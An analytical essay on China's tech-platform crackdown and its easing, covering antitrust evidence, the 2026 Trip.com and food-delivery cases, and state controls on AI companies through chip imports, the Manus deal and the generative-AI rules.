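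Khoo, Lai and Tian (2025), in *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga*, applied this method to SAMR's case. They estimate that Alibaba's abnormal return in Hong Kong was between −8.6% and −18.2% when SAMR announced its investigation in December 2020. The abnormal return was as high as +7.3% when SAMR announced the fine the following April, a rise they attribute to relief that the uncertainty was over. Over the whole investigation, Alibaba's shares lost 17% to 25% relative to the expected return.

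By their calculation, the fine equalled 4.2% of the value Alibaba lost around the two announcements and 1.8% of its loss over the longer period. The fine was $2.78 billion, so these percentages imply losses of about $66 billion and $154 billion. Even the larger figure is well under half of the $400 billion Alibaba had lost by September 2021. Other regulatory action, above all against Ant, probably accounts for part of the rest.

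The estimate for the longer period is less reliable. JD.com lost 17% to 20% over the same months, nearly as much as Alibaba, although it was one of the rivals the case was supposed to help. Much of Alibaba's fall therefore probably had an industry-wide cause, such as fear of further regulation.

Khoo and colleagues also combined data from similar companies into a "synthetic Alibaba" to estimate how Alibaba would have done without the investigation. By this comparison, the investigation lowered Alibaba's gross profit margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of sales, by 7% to 9%. Harder competition for merchants could explain the drop, but so could growth at Alibaba's grocery chain, Fresh Hippo, because groceries usually earn thin margins.

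*Impact of Antitrust Events on Firm Market Value* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese and American internet platforms using daily share prices from 2010 to 2022. A Chinese company's shares fell when regulators opened an investigation of it and rose when they closed it. Its competitors' shares rose when the investigation opened. *Regulating big tech in China*, a summary by Zhao, one of the researchers, names JD.com and Pinduoduo among the companies that gained when the Alibaba case opened. European and American antitrust actions had little effect on the American platforms' shares. The study's main weakness is that its evidence on Chinese investigations comes mostly from two cases, Alibaba and Meituan, both during a wider campaign.

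Khoo and colleagues found a less certain gain for rivals when the Alibaba case opened. Some rivals' shares rose, while others did not change significantly. The results probably differ because the two studies chose different rivals and measured share prices over different days. In both studies, the shares of some leading rivals fell when the case closed. Investors may have expected SAMR to investigate those companies next, and it opened its investigation of Meituan 16 days after fining Alibaba.

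### Fewer new companies in the platforms' markets

If the large platforms had been keeping start-ups out of their markets, the crackdown should have let more in. Zhou Xiang, who oversaw early-stage investments at China Renaissance, expected this in January 2021. He told Bloomberg Businessweek (*China Comes For Its Tech Giants*, 2021) that venture capitalists had sometimes dropped a deal because a technology giant might one day enter the same business.

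Rong, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, found the opposite. They compared 41 industries where six large platforms had a strong presence, such as ride-hailing and online games, with 127 others. Their data covered 19,196 new companies and 16,984 investments in the 12 months before and the 12 months after SAMR's final antitrust guidelines of February 2021. They excluded investments by the six platforms.

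| Monthly average per industry | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, 41 exposed industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −0.35 |
| Investments, 127 other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +1.34 |
| New companies, 41 exposed industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −3.01 |
| New companies, 127 other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −1.91 |

The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the exposed group. For investments, this gives:

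−0.35 − 1.34 = −1.69 a month.

About four-fifths of this gap comes from growth in the other industries. The fall in the exposed industries was too small to be statistically significant, so they mainly missed out on the growth that the others had.

The researchers' full model also accounts for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affect every industry in a given month. *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, later put the relative decline at 22.66% for investments and 17.37% for new companies. The 2023 version's figure for investments was 26.73%, a logarithmic coefficient mistakenly reported as a percentage. It converts to a fall of about 23%.

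Most of the decline was in seed and other early funding. New companies in the exposed industries also became less likely to resemble the large platforms. The results held when the researchers compared the exposed industries only with the most similar ones. They also held when the researchers left out education, so the tutoring ban does not explain them.

The study cannot easily separate the effect of the antitrust guidelines from that of the rest of the crackdown. Within the same 12 months, the CAC removed Didi from the app stores and the NPPA stopped licensing games, and both actions hit exposed industries. The comparison may also overstate the harm. When an investor moves money from a delivery start-up to a company in an unexposed industry, average investment falls in the exposed group and rises in the other, so the gap widens even though total investment is unchanged.

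### Whether the crackdown entrenched the large companies

The fall in new companies is the best evidence for Angela Zhang's claim that the crackdown entrenched the dominant platforms. She told The Strategist that the crackdown had produced "few, if any, positive outcomes" and that regulators should have acted against the large companies' acquisitions much earlier.

Alibaba's experience is the best evidence on the other side. Its margins fell, and investors at first expected some of its rivals to gain. It probably stopped openly demanding that merchants sell only on its platforms, which let them reach shoppers on other sites. Pinduoduo's parent company briefly overtook Alibaba in market value in late 2023, though Pinduoduo was already a strong competitor before the crackdown and other factors contributed to its success.

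The platforms also reduced their investments in other companies. Rong and colleagues note that Tencent cut its stake in JD.com from 17% to 2.3% in December 2021, and that ByteDance disbanded its strategic investment department the next month. Start-ups became less likely to come under a large platform's influence, but they also lost a source of funding.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things. Rong and colleagues counted investments and new companies, while the evidence on Alibaba concerns rivalry among existing companies. A market can attract fewer start-ups while its established companies compete harder. Rong and colleagues called their subject "competition" in 2023 and "entrepreneurship" in the published version, *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*. The later term describes their data better.

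Zhang is probably right that the crackdown discouraged people from starting new platforms. Her claim fits Alibaba's case poorly, since the company faced stronger competition afterwards. She may also underestimate the benefit to merchants, but share prices and profit margins do not measure that benefit. A better test would compare the fees and sales of merchants that Alibaba had pressed to sell only on its platforms with those of merchants it had not.

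### From consumer internet to chips

Zhang also argues that the crackdown helped the state steer investment towards "hard technology", a loose term for fields such as semiconductors, robotics and advanced manufacturing. If she is right, the crackdown redirected technological effort as well as slowing it. For example, if 1,000 engineers left game studios and 800 of them went on to design chips, games would develop more slowly but chips would develop faster.

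The figures for 2021 support her. The Japan Times (2022) reported that venture investment in China reached a record $130.6 billion that year, about 50% more than in 2020, and that investors had turned from internet services to semiconductors, robotics and business software. Angelo Yu, the founder of a self-driving vehicle company in Guiyang, said that investors had previously questioned his expensive, slow business but that raising money was no longer a problem.

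But the shift began before the crackdown. The Japan Times traces it to 2018, when the United States banned exports of American technology to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that then had to close much of its business. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* reports that government venture investment, which favours manufacturing more than private investment does, surged after 2014. The crackdown started only in the last two months of 2020. CGTN's *China's tech pivot* (2021) cited an investment firm's estimate that Chinese semiconductor companies received more than $22 billion that year, five times as much as in 2019.

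It is hard to tell how much the crackdown added to chip investment. The Japan Times put funding for chip start-ups in 2021 at $8.8 billion, while Feng, in the South China Morning Post, put it at $22.5 billion. The difference suggests that they counted different companies or deals. Feng's figure may not be comparable with CGTN's for 2020, but if it is, chip investment hardly grew in 2021, the first full year of the crackdown.

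Private investment then fell sharply. MacroPolo's *Are China's VCs All In on Hard Tech?* (2024) examined more than 5,600 investments, worth $54 billion, by 40 leading private venture firms from 2020 to 2023. Between 2020–2021 and 2022–2023, the number of deals fell by 46% and their value by 54%, which implies a drop from about $37 billion to about $17 billion.

MacroPolo also found that hard technology's share of investment had grown, but the amount invested in it could still have fallen because total investment fell. If the share had risen from 40% to 60%, for example, investment in hard technology would have fallen from $14.8 billion to $10.2 billion. The analysis has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the decline the crackdown caused.

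Foreign investors were also leaving. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that their share of Chinese venture investment fell from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, mainly because of tensions with the United States. State money increasingly replaced private money, and by 2024 it made up 82% of new contributions to venture funds.

The crackdown therefore probably sped up investors' existing shift from consumer internet companies to hard technology, and it also contributed to a fall in overall private investment. The shift matters for AI because investors often treat AI as hard technology. Sean Xiang, who runs the private-equity firm Hermitage Capital, did so when he discussed the shift with the South China Morning Post. Pressure on shopping and games may have left more money for AI, and by July 2023 an analyst at Saxo Markets expected the large internet companies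 to spend increasing amounts on it.

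## Why the pressure was eased from 2022 to 2025, and what returned in 2026

The Hang Seng Tech Index lost nearly a fifth of its value on 14 and 15 March 2022. Investors feared that the United States would expel Chinese companies from its exchanges, that new Covid lockdowns would hurt the economy, and that regulators would take further action against the platforms. On 16 March Vice-Premier Liu He called a meeting of the Financial Stability and Development Committee, which had turned against Ant's lending business in October 2020.

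*State Council committee stresses economic, financial stability* (Xinhua, 2022) reports that the committee wanted to keep the main economic indicators "within an appropriate range" and the capital market stable. *Key meeting stresses sound development of platforms* (He, 2022) reports that the committee also called for platform regulation based on market principles and the rule of law. The same day, the People's Bank of China (2022) promised to press ahead with the rectification of large platform companies and finish it "as soon as possible", so officials were promising to end the campaign without cancelling any part of it.

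Investors cared most about the end. The Hang Seng Tech Index rose 22% that day. The Shanghai Composite, which includes neither Alibaba nor Tencent, rose only 3.48%, according to China Daily's *国务院金融委重磅发声提振市场信心 Govt pledges measures to boost growth* (2022).

### Softer words and slower releases

On 29 April 2022 the Politburo promised support for the platform economy. On 17 May, at a meeting of the country's main political advisory body, Liu He backed share sales by technology companies at home and abroad (translated in DigiChina's *Liu He*, 2022). At the time, Didi was preparing to delist from the New York Stock Exchange under pressure from the CAC. In June, *Support welcomed for platform economy* (Fan and Liu, 2022) described a government meeting that praised the platforms for stabilising employment and urged them to speed up research in artificial intelligence, cloud computing and processors.

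Regulators took much longer to let the companies go.

| Step | Date | Months after 16 March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The NPPA licenses new games again | April 2022 | 1 |
| The CAC lets Didi register new users | January 2023 | 10 |
| Regulators fine Ant and end its rectification | July 2023 | 16 |
| SAMR ends Alibaba's rectification | August 2024 | 29 |

The law became stricter even as official language softened. In June 2022 the legislature amended the Anti-Monopoly Law, raising the maximum fine for an unreported merger from 500,000 yuan to 5 million, or to 10% of a company's yearly sales if the merger harmed competition.

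Officials tried to show companies what they were still allowed to do. He Lifeng, who ran the state planning agency, promised the legislature a set of "green light" investment cases, according to China Daily's *'Green lights' for healthy digital economy* (2022). In December 2022, the leaders' annual economic conference promised to help platforms create jobs and compete abroad. The planning agency published the cases in July 2023, praising investments by companies such as Tencent and Alibaba in fields including semiconductors and self-driving cars.

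These statements never renounced supervision. The lawyers Xie, Chen and Ren (2025) collected the official wording of the next two years in *坚持监管规范和促进发展并重*. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for both innovation and a sound system of regular supervision for platforms. That December the economic conference called for stronger regulation and healthy development in the same sentence, so an official could have cited it in support of either.

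### The gaming draft of December 2023

The NPPA discovered how far the leaders' priorities had moved when it published draft rules for online games on Friday, 22 December 2023. The limits of 2021 had applied to children, but this draft reached into what adults spent. It had four main provisions on spending:

- Every game would have to set a limit on how much a player could pay in, and publish it. The draft left the amount to the company.
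- Games would have to show a warning when a player spent irrationally.
- Companies could no longer reward players for logging in every day, for making their first payment or for making several payments in a row.
- Companies could not offer or tolerate speculation in virtual items at high prices, including through auctions.

Another article barred games from forcing players into combat with each other.

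Most large Chinese games are free to download, and they use the banned rewards to turn players into paying customers. Tencent's shares fell 12% that day and NetEase's fell 25%. Reuters put their combined loss in market value at nearly $80 billion. Games in China brought in only about a fifth of Tencent's revenue at the time. If investors had valued all of Tencent's revenue equally, a 12% fall would have meant they expected it to lose more than half of that business. Games earn better margins than some of Tencent's other businesses, but investors probably also feared a return of the 2021 crackdown.

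The NPPA retreated almost at once. On Saturday it said it would study the objections to the articles on combat and spending and revise the draft. On Monday it licensed 105 new domestic games. On 2 January 2024 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Feng Shixin had lost his post as head of the publishing bureau in the Party's Propaganda Department, which oversees the NPPA. No official confirmed that the draft was the reason, though the timing makes it likely. The draft had disappeared from the NPPA's website by 23 January, the day after public comment closed. The agency did not announce that it had dropped the rules.

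In Angela Zhang's account of Chinese regulation, bad news reaches the leaders late because it has to pass through officials who are reluctant to report it. Share prices bypass those officials, so a leader could see how investors had received the draft by checking the stock market on Friday afternoon. But prices reflect shareholders' losses and very little of anyone else's. The Hang Seng does not move when a player spends a month's wages on virtual items, so leaders who watch the market closely will learn more about what a rule costs shareholders than about the harm it was meant to prevent.

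Market losses alone also don't force a retreat. Internet companies lost $260 billion in two days in November 2020, more than three times the December 2023 loss, and the campaign went on for another year and a half. By December 2023 the leaders had spent 21 months trying to restore confidence, so market losses now counted against the regulator. Feng's removal, if the report is right, also gave other officials a reason to find out what the leaders wanted before publishing anything that might frighten investors.

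### Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs and the private economy law

Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing on 17 February 2025, his first such meeting since 2018. Jack Ma sat in the front row. Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, also attended, as did Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, whose R1 model had startled American investors a few weeks earlier. Xi told them that private companies had broad prospects and that it was time for them to show their talents.

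The official list of speakers at the meeting had six entrepreneurs, including the heads of Huawei, the electric-car maker BYD, the phone maker Xiaomi and the robot maker Unitree. None of the six ran a platform company, which is more informative than Ma's return, the focus of coverage abroad. The leaders had forgiven the platforms, at least in public, but presented manufacturers as the model.

The meeting had little effect on enforcement because the big cases had already closed. The following month, SAMR's minister, Luo Wen, set out the agency's 2025 plans for platforms. Xie and his colleagues list these as fairer platform rules, lower fees for small merchants, cleaner livestream shopping, and better treatment of workers under platforms' algorithms.

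The legislature passed the Private Economy Promotion Law, China's first law devoted to private business, on 30 April 2025, and it took effect on 20 May. It promises private companies equal access to every field the state has not expressly closed, and equal treatment in public tenders. It restricts officials from freezing more property than a case requires or using police powers to settle commercial disputes, and it presses public bodies to pay their bills on time. The law also affirms the Party's leadership of the private economy.

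Most of these protections are aimed at local governments that raid businesses for money. They would have done little for Ant, Alibaba or Didi, because the new law did not change the powers regulators had used against them. In the month the law came into force, SAMR summoned the three largest food-delivery platforms over their price war.

### Which explanation fits the dates

Five explanations for the easing are common, and each implies that it should have begun at a different time.

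Weak growth is the explanation that best fits the easing. The economy grew by only 4% in the last quarter of 2021, and on 5 March 2022 the government set a growth target of about 5.5% for the year. Liu He's committee met eleven days later, on Wednesday 16 March. The economy had been slowing since the previous summer, so if this explanation is right, the leaders acted several months late, as Zhang's theory would predict. The two-day fall in share prices, rather than weak growth, explains why they acted on that particular day.

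Youth unemployment rose slightly too late to have started the easing. The official urban rate for people aged 16 to 24 was about 16% in March 2022. It reached 19.9% in July and peaked at 21.3% in June 2023, after which the statistics office stopped publishing it for several months. Youth unemployment can explain the emphasis on employment from June 2022 onwards, and it gave the leaders a reason not to reverse the easing.

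The order to finish the cases quickly came before companies had completed their rectification, which counts against the view of some observers that the state had simply finished what it set out to do. Regulators did close the cases one by one as companies complied, but in March 2022 Didi had still not satisfied the CAC, and Ant needed another sixteen months. SAMR later found that Trip.com was making hotels sign exclusive agreements throughout this period. The state had therefore ended exclusive dealing at Alibaba and Meituan at most, not across the industry.

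The American restrictions on advanced chips came in October 2022, seven months after the turn. They may explain why the "green light" cases favoured semiconductors. The American threat to remove Chinese companies from US exchanges fits the March 2022 timing better, and it was one cause of the sell-off.

AI is the weakest explanation for the start of the easing, though it helps explain the later stages well. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after the leaders began reassuring platforms. Officials who met in June 2022 listed AI alongside blockchain as something platforms should research, so it was hardly the main reason. AI clearly mattered much more by February 2025, when DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended Xi Jinping's meeting with entrepreneurs.

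China's leaders seem to have stopped the crackdown because markets panicked while the economy was slowing. They then had more to lose by resuming it, because they needed technology firms for jobs, chips and AI.

### The Trip.com case

SAMR opened an investigation of Trip.com in January 2026 and announced its decision on 25 July. Mondaq's *A Costly Trip* calls the case the agency's first significant action against a technology company since the Alibaba and Meituan cases of 2021. That overlooks the food-safety fines of April 2026, but the gap of more than four years between abuse-of-dominance cases against large consumer platforms is the clearest sign of how far enforcement had relaxed.

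Trip.com had more than half of China's online hotel-booking market from 2020 to 2025. It sorted hotels into tiers, much as Alibaba had graded its merchants. "Special-tier" hotels could not offer rooms on rival sites. "Gold-tier" hotels had to give Trip.com a lower price than they gave its competitors, and hotels without a label could not charge less elsewhere. Trip.com enforced these terms with software, including a "price-adjustment assistant" and an "AI business assistant" that looked for cheaper rooms on other sites and prompted hotels to change their prices. Hotels that disobeyed could drop in the search results, disappear from the site or lose their deposits.

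SAMR fined Trip.com 3.52 billion yuan, or 7.5% of its 2025 sales in China, compared with 4% for Alibaba and 3% for Meituan. It also confiscated 1.66 billion yuan of illegal gains, which it had not done to Alibaba or Meituan. The 7.5% rate implies sales of about 47 billion yuan, so the fine and the confiscation together came to about 11% of the year's sales. Trip.com also had to return 122 million yuan in deposits to hotels. If SAMR measured the gains correctly, the company lost about three times what it made by breaking the law.

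Investors reacted as they had in the Alibaba case. Trip.com's shares fell about 40% during the investigation, compared with about 7% for the Hang Seng Index, and then jumped by as much as 7.7% after the penalty, according to The Business Times' *Trip.com fine in China antitrust case unlikely to materially change hotel pricing*. The company accepted the decision and published 19 corrective measures, the first two of which end the exclusive agreements and the lowest-price demands (Leung, 2026, *Trip.com announces remediation measures after 5.3 bln yuan fine for market domination*).

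The dates in the decision suggest that the crackdown did not deter the whole industry. SAMR dated the abuse from 2020, so Trip.com kept demanding exclusivity while SAMR was fining Alibaba and Meituan for the same thing, and for four years after SAMR had published its reasoning. Local regulators had already summoned the company and ordered it to correct its conduct. When regulators impose many penalties in a short period and then stop, other companies can gamble that they won't be penalized, and Trip.com avoided a penalty for five years.

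### Ending the food-delivery price war

The other main target in 2026 was the subsidy race among food-delivery platforms. In April 2025 JD.com, a newcomer to food delivery, began a 10-billion-yuan subsidy campaign. Alibaba and Meituan responded with their own subsidies, and some meals became free. Meituan's main business lost 14.1 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025. Fudan University researchers, cited in cnyes's *拒絕無效內卷* (2026), found that orders at more than 40,000 restaurants rose 7% after competition intensified in July 2025, but the restaurants' profits fell 8.9%.

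None of the three platforms could safely stop its subsidies alone, so the obvious remedy was an order to all of them. SAMR first tried summoning the platforms, in May and July 2025, and asking them to compete rationally, but the subsidies continued.

The state then raised the pressure in steps. On 9 January 2026 the State Council's antitrust office opened an investigation of the whole food delivery industry. *China investiga competencia entre plataformas de reparto de comida* (Zhang and Woo, 2026) connects the investigation to deflation, since consumer prices had not risen in 2025 against an official target of around 2%. On 25 March SAMR's website reposted a state newspaper commentary that said the delivery war should end. Meituan's shares rose almost 14% that day, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國官方釋出禁打補貼戰訊號 3大外送平台股價跟漲* (2026), because investors in all three major delivery companies stood to gain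 if it ended. AsiaOne's *China issues draft rules on food delivery subsidy* (2026) reported that in June SAMR drafted rules to stop platforms from forcing merchants to join or pay for subsidy campaigns.

By the third quarter of 2026, Meituan's average subsidy had fallen to 1.3–1.4 yuan an order, half its level a year earlier. The company earned 2.1 billion yuan after losing 18.6 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to City News Service's *Weekend Buzz* (2026).

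State pressure was not the only reason the price war eased. Heavy losses had given the companies their own reasons to stop, and Inside Retail's *Inside China's food delivery price war and why regulators are intervening* (2026) noted that subsidies were already easing in January. But the day before the investigation, Alibaba had said it would invest more in delivery in 2026 and aim for first place. Its revenue from rapid delivery rose 45% in the quarter to June, according to *Alibaba-Aktie mit kräftigen Verlusten* (2026). The state seems to have slowed one form of competition, more than a year after its first request, while the companies kept competing for the same market.

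The case also shows how flexible antitrust enforcement can be. SAMR acted against Trip.com's lowest-price demands, which kept hotel prices up on rival sites, and against food delivery prices that the government considered too low. Both actions fitted the official campaign against "involution", the Chinese term for competition so intense that nobody gains from it. China's leaders had called for action against involution at their economic conference in December 2024.

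### Whether 2026 was a second crackdown

The economist Zhu Tian told Chen in June 2026 that "it's not a crackdown," though he found the new worries understandable. On the Thursday of that week alone, regulators made at least four announcements about companies. *Trung Quốc siết Big Tech nhưng tránh kịch bản 2021*, an article on the Vietnamese trade site dientuungdung.vn, gives the usual argument for Zhu's view, that Beijing now needs private companies for growth, jobs and AI, so it corrects particular conduct and leaves their business models alone.

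The penalties mostly support this. The largest after Trip.com's were April's fines, totalling 3.597 billion yuan, over "ghost" restaurants, which had no kitchen and took orders online with forged licences. Investigators found 67,604 of these shops, which passed cake orders to whichever real kitchen bid lowest, according to Caixin's *Sweeping Probe Exposes China's Ghost Takeout Scam* (2026). A regulator would have reason to act against that even without seeking political control. All seven platforms stayed in business after the fines, and in the published cases no regulator removed a major platform's app from the stores as the CAC had with Didi.

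Five years after Alibaba gave in without a hearing, Pinduoduo was apparently still prepared to resist an inspection. Caixin reports that it obstructed investigators, and Inside Retail, citing the Financial Times, reports that an inspection at its parent company's Shanghai headquarters ended in a physical altercation. Pinduoduo's share of the fines was 1.52 billion yuan. SAMR also fined the platforms' legal representatives and food-safety directors a total of 19.7 million yuan, according to Xinhua's *A Cake Order That Led to a Massive Fine* (2026).

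Some of the crackdown's campaign-style enforcement has also survived, but with a smaller target. On 1 December the broadcasting regulator held a meeting on micro-dramas, series of very short episodes made for phones. It gave platforms until the end of the year to stop paying people to watch, and told them to add rest reminders and cut back on plots about domineering chief executives. Executives from about a dozen platforms, including Tencent, Douyin and Meituan, attended, and officials announced that 195,000 harmful or vulgar items had been removed, according to HK01's *廣電治理微短劇* (2026).

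Zhu's description is right about scale. In 2021 several regulators targeted how the companies made money, raised capital and gained customers. In 2026 SAMR handled most of the enforcement, published its grounds and let companies carry on once they had paid. It is less clear that enforcement has become regular. SAMR took no action against large platforms' exclusive dealing for four years, then acted within about a year of a new slogan from the leadership, which looks a lot like the pattern Zhang described.

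### What the leaders would no longer pay for, and what they kept

Another sell-off tested the leaders' resolve in October. On the 21st SAMR announced that it had met e-commerce platforms about product quality. It imposed no fines and issued no new rules, but Alibaba fell more than 6% the next day and the Hang Seng Tech Index fell 5.03%. The meeting, which The Business Times blamed, explains only part of the fall. Investors were also doubting that spending on AI would pay off, and companies that are not e-commerce platforms fell too. 每日经济新闻's *港股收盘：恒生科技指数跌5% 锂电池股继续走低* (2026) reported that shares in the battery maker CATL fell more than 7% and those in a maker of optical fibre almost 12%. 联合早报's *中国监管部门要求电商平台加强质量管理 阿里港股跌逾6%* reported that the index had by then lost 31% since the start of the year.

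At the end of October, mainland media reported that financial regulators would meet the big banks to discuss cheaper loans for companies buying back their own shares (The Standard, *China regulators act to support stocks after October slump, mainland media reports*, 2026). SAMR continued to penalize platforms, announcing a small fine on a firm controlled by Baidu on 20 November. In March 2022 and December 2023, officials had calmed investors by softening regulation. This time they reportedly turned to credit instead, which suggests that a falling market no longer protects the platforms from regulators as well as it did, at least while the penalties stay narrow.

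The state stopped because of economy-wide problems (a market panic, slower growth and too few jobs for young people), never because of losses at one company. Alibaba lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value without winning any visible concession, and Trip.com lost 40% of its value before SAMR had reached a decision. The leaders therefore risk little by issuing a narrow order, even in a weak economy, but an order that frightened investors in every technology company would be much harder to sustain.

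The authorities gave up none of their powers when they eased the pressure. The state can still refuse a listing, withhold a game licence, remove an app or summon an executive, and since 2022 the antitrust law has allowed larger fines than it did when SAMR punished Alibaba. On 2 December 2026 SAMR set out its plans for the five years to 2030. It intends to study "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a start-up to stop it becoming a rival, and collusion between algorithms. It will also create a fast track for merger reviews in integrated circuits, commercial spaceflight and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines, as China News Service reported.

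## How the state controls AI companies today

Companies in China face official controls as they build and sell AI products. A company needs chips and money before it can train a model. It then has to register the service and keep its output within the content rules, and officials can take the product offline later. Several agencies enforce these controls, and they have been much stricter about what AI products do in public than about how capable the underlying models become.

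### Access to Nvidia chips

The American company Nvidia makes the chips that Chinese developers most want for training large models. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. More recently, Beijing has also stopped purchases that Washington allowed.

In September 2025 the CAC told companies including Alibaba to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within US export limits, and several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. The CAC did not publish the instruction, but unnamed sources disclosed it.

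Beijing then restricted the H200, a data-centre chip that President Trump had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the customs authorities told their agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. One of the sources for these events, quoted in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, called the policy "basically a ban for now".

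Officials loosened the ban in July. They told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply for a limited number of H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be under 200,000. Officials offered the chips for training and wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model).

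CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. These figures also come from unnamed sources, and the ministries did not respond to questions. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, Nvidia has confirmed only that it no longer ships the H200 and related chips to China, and it gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion of them to Chinese customers in the previous quarter, but those sales do not show that the chips entered the mainland.

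The restrictions are expensive for AI companies. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A shortage can also slow training. A training run that needs 3 million chip-days of computing would take 300 days on 10,000 chips but 50 days on 60,000.

Companies can make up part of the difference by using Chinese processors or less powerful American ones, or by renting computing power abroad. CNA cites a report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards. Washington has made renting harder. Since 19 November 2026, some overseas data centres have needed an American licence to provide Chinese companies with significant computing power from advanced American chips, according to Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving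 Chinese firms*. If a Chinese laboratory falls behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay Beijing caused.

China's leaders have therefore shown that they will accept some delay in AI development, apparently for the sake of self-sufficiency. Every Chinese processor a company has to buy brings money and experience to a Chinese chipmaker, and the leaders may expect to recover the lost time once domestic chips improve. They made an exception for training, which does the most to make models more capable.

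### Meta's purchase of Manus

Beijing also limits who may buy a Chinese AI company. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, such as browsing the internet and writing reports. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until it moved to Singapore in summer 2025 and laid off staff in China. In December 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion.

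Meta said that after its purchase of the AI startup Manus, no Chinese owners would remain and Manus would stop operating in China, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Chinese authorities still began an investigation in January. In March they barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, as The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to reverse it. The one-sentence announcement, carried in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), gave no reasons.

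Meta had already bought Manus and built its technology into Meta's own products. In August, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since Meta took over on 29 December (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). By early September the founders were running the company again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

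Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, considers the ban on Meta's takeover of Manus probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover of a Chinese AI company under security rules that took effect in 2021. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order named the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, and interprets this as a sign that officials were focusing on the underlying Chinese business rather than its Singapore registration. The order shows that registering offshore now gives a company with Chinese roots little protection.

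The NDRC also achieved more than the CAC, which never fully undid Didi's listing. Neither Meta nor a company in Singapore was easy for a Chinese agency to pressure. The travel ban on the founders probably helped, though Meta may have had its own reasons to comply.

A person quoted by the Financial Times saw the order blocking Meta's acquisition of Manus partly as a warning to others and partly as a bargaining chip before Trump's summit with Xi in May, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. An analyst who spoke to the Associated Press compared the order to America's own restrictions on technology and investment. The NDRC had also said in April that it would look much more closely at foreign investment in AI companies, especially from the United States (*China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*). The securities regulator was tightening the rules for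 companies that list through offshore parents (Withers, *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*, 2026).

This shows that the state will make AI founders and investors give up a great deal of money for security reasons. But the order put no limit on what Manus could build. The state apparently wanted to keep a useful technology away from an American competitor, and a government that wanted the technology developed as fast as possible could have given the same order.

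### Training and the exemption for research

China's main rules for chatbots and image generators are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued them on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that "research, develop, and use" the technology without offering such a service to the public, though China's general laws on data and personal information still apply to their work.

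It is less clear whether the April 2023 draft would have covered such research. DigiChina's translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), applies the draft to the research, development and use of generative AI products, and separately to public services, so private experiments would be included. But the Chinese sentence can also mean that the rules covered research and use only where a company served the public. Inside Privacy's law-firm commentary, *China proposes draft measures to regulate generative AI*, read it that way. The regulators may never have intended to cover private research, but the final text settled the question in the companies' favour.

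Most of the other changes also helped the companies.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research not offered to the public | No express exemption | Expressly exempt |
| Security assessment before release | Every public service | Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that data are true and accurate | Provider must take effective steps to improve truth and accuracy |
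| Prohibited output | Provider must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Provider must stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings, suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension, no fines |

In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng think that comments from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime influenced the 90-day revision. They also point to new articles that promote innovation, including Article 3, which provides for "tolerant and cautious" regulation. This closely resembles the "tolerant and prudent" approach that Hou describes for internet platforms before 2020.

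The missing fines matter less than they appear to, because under both versions, regulators must first apply existing laws, including the Personal Information Protection Law, which the CAC used to fine Didi. A fine of 100,000 yuan would also have been trivial for a company of Didi's size.

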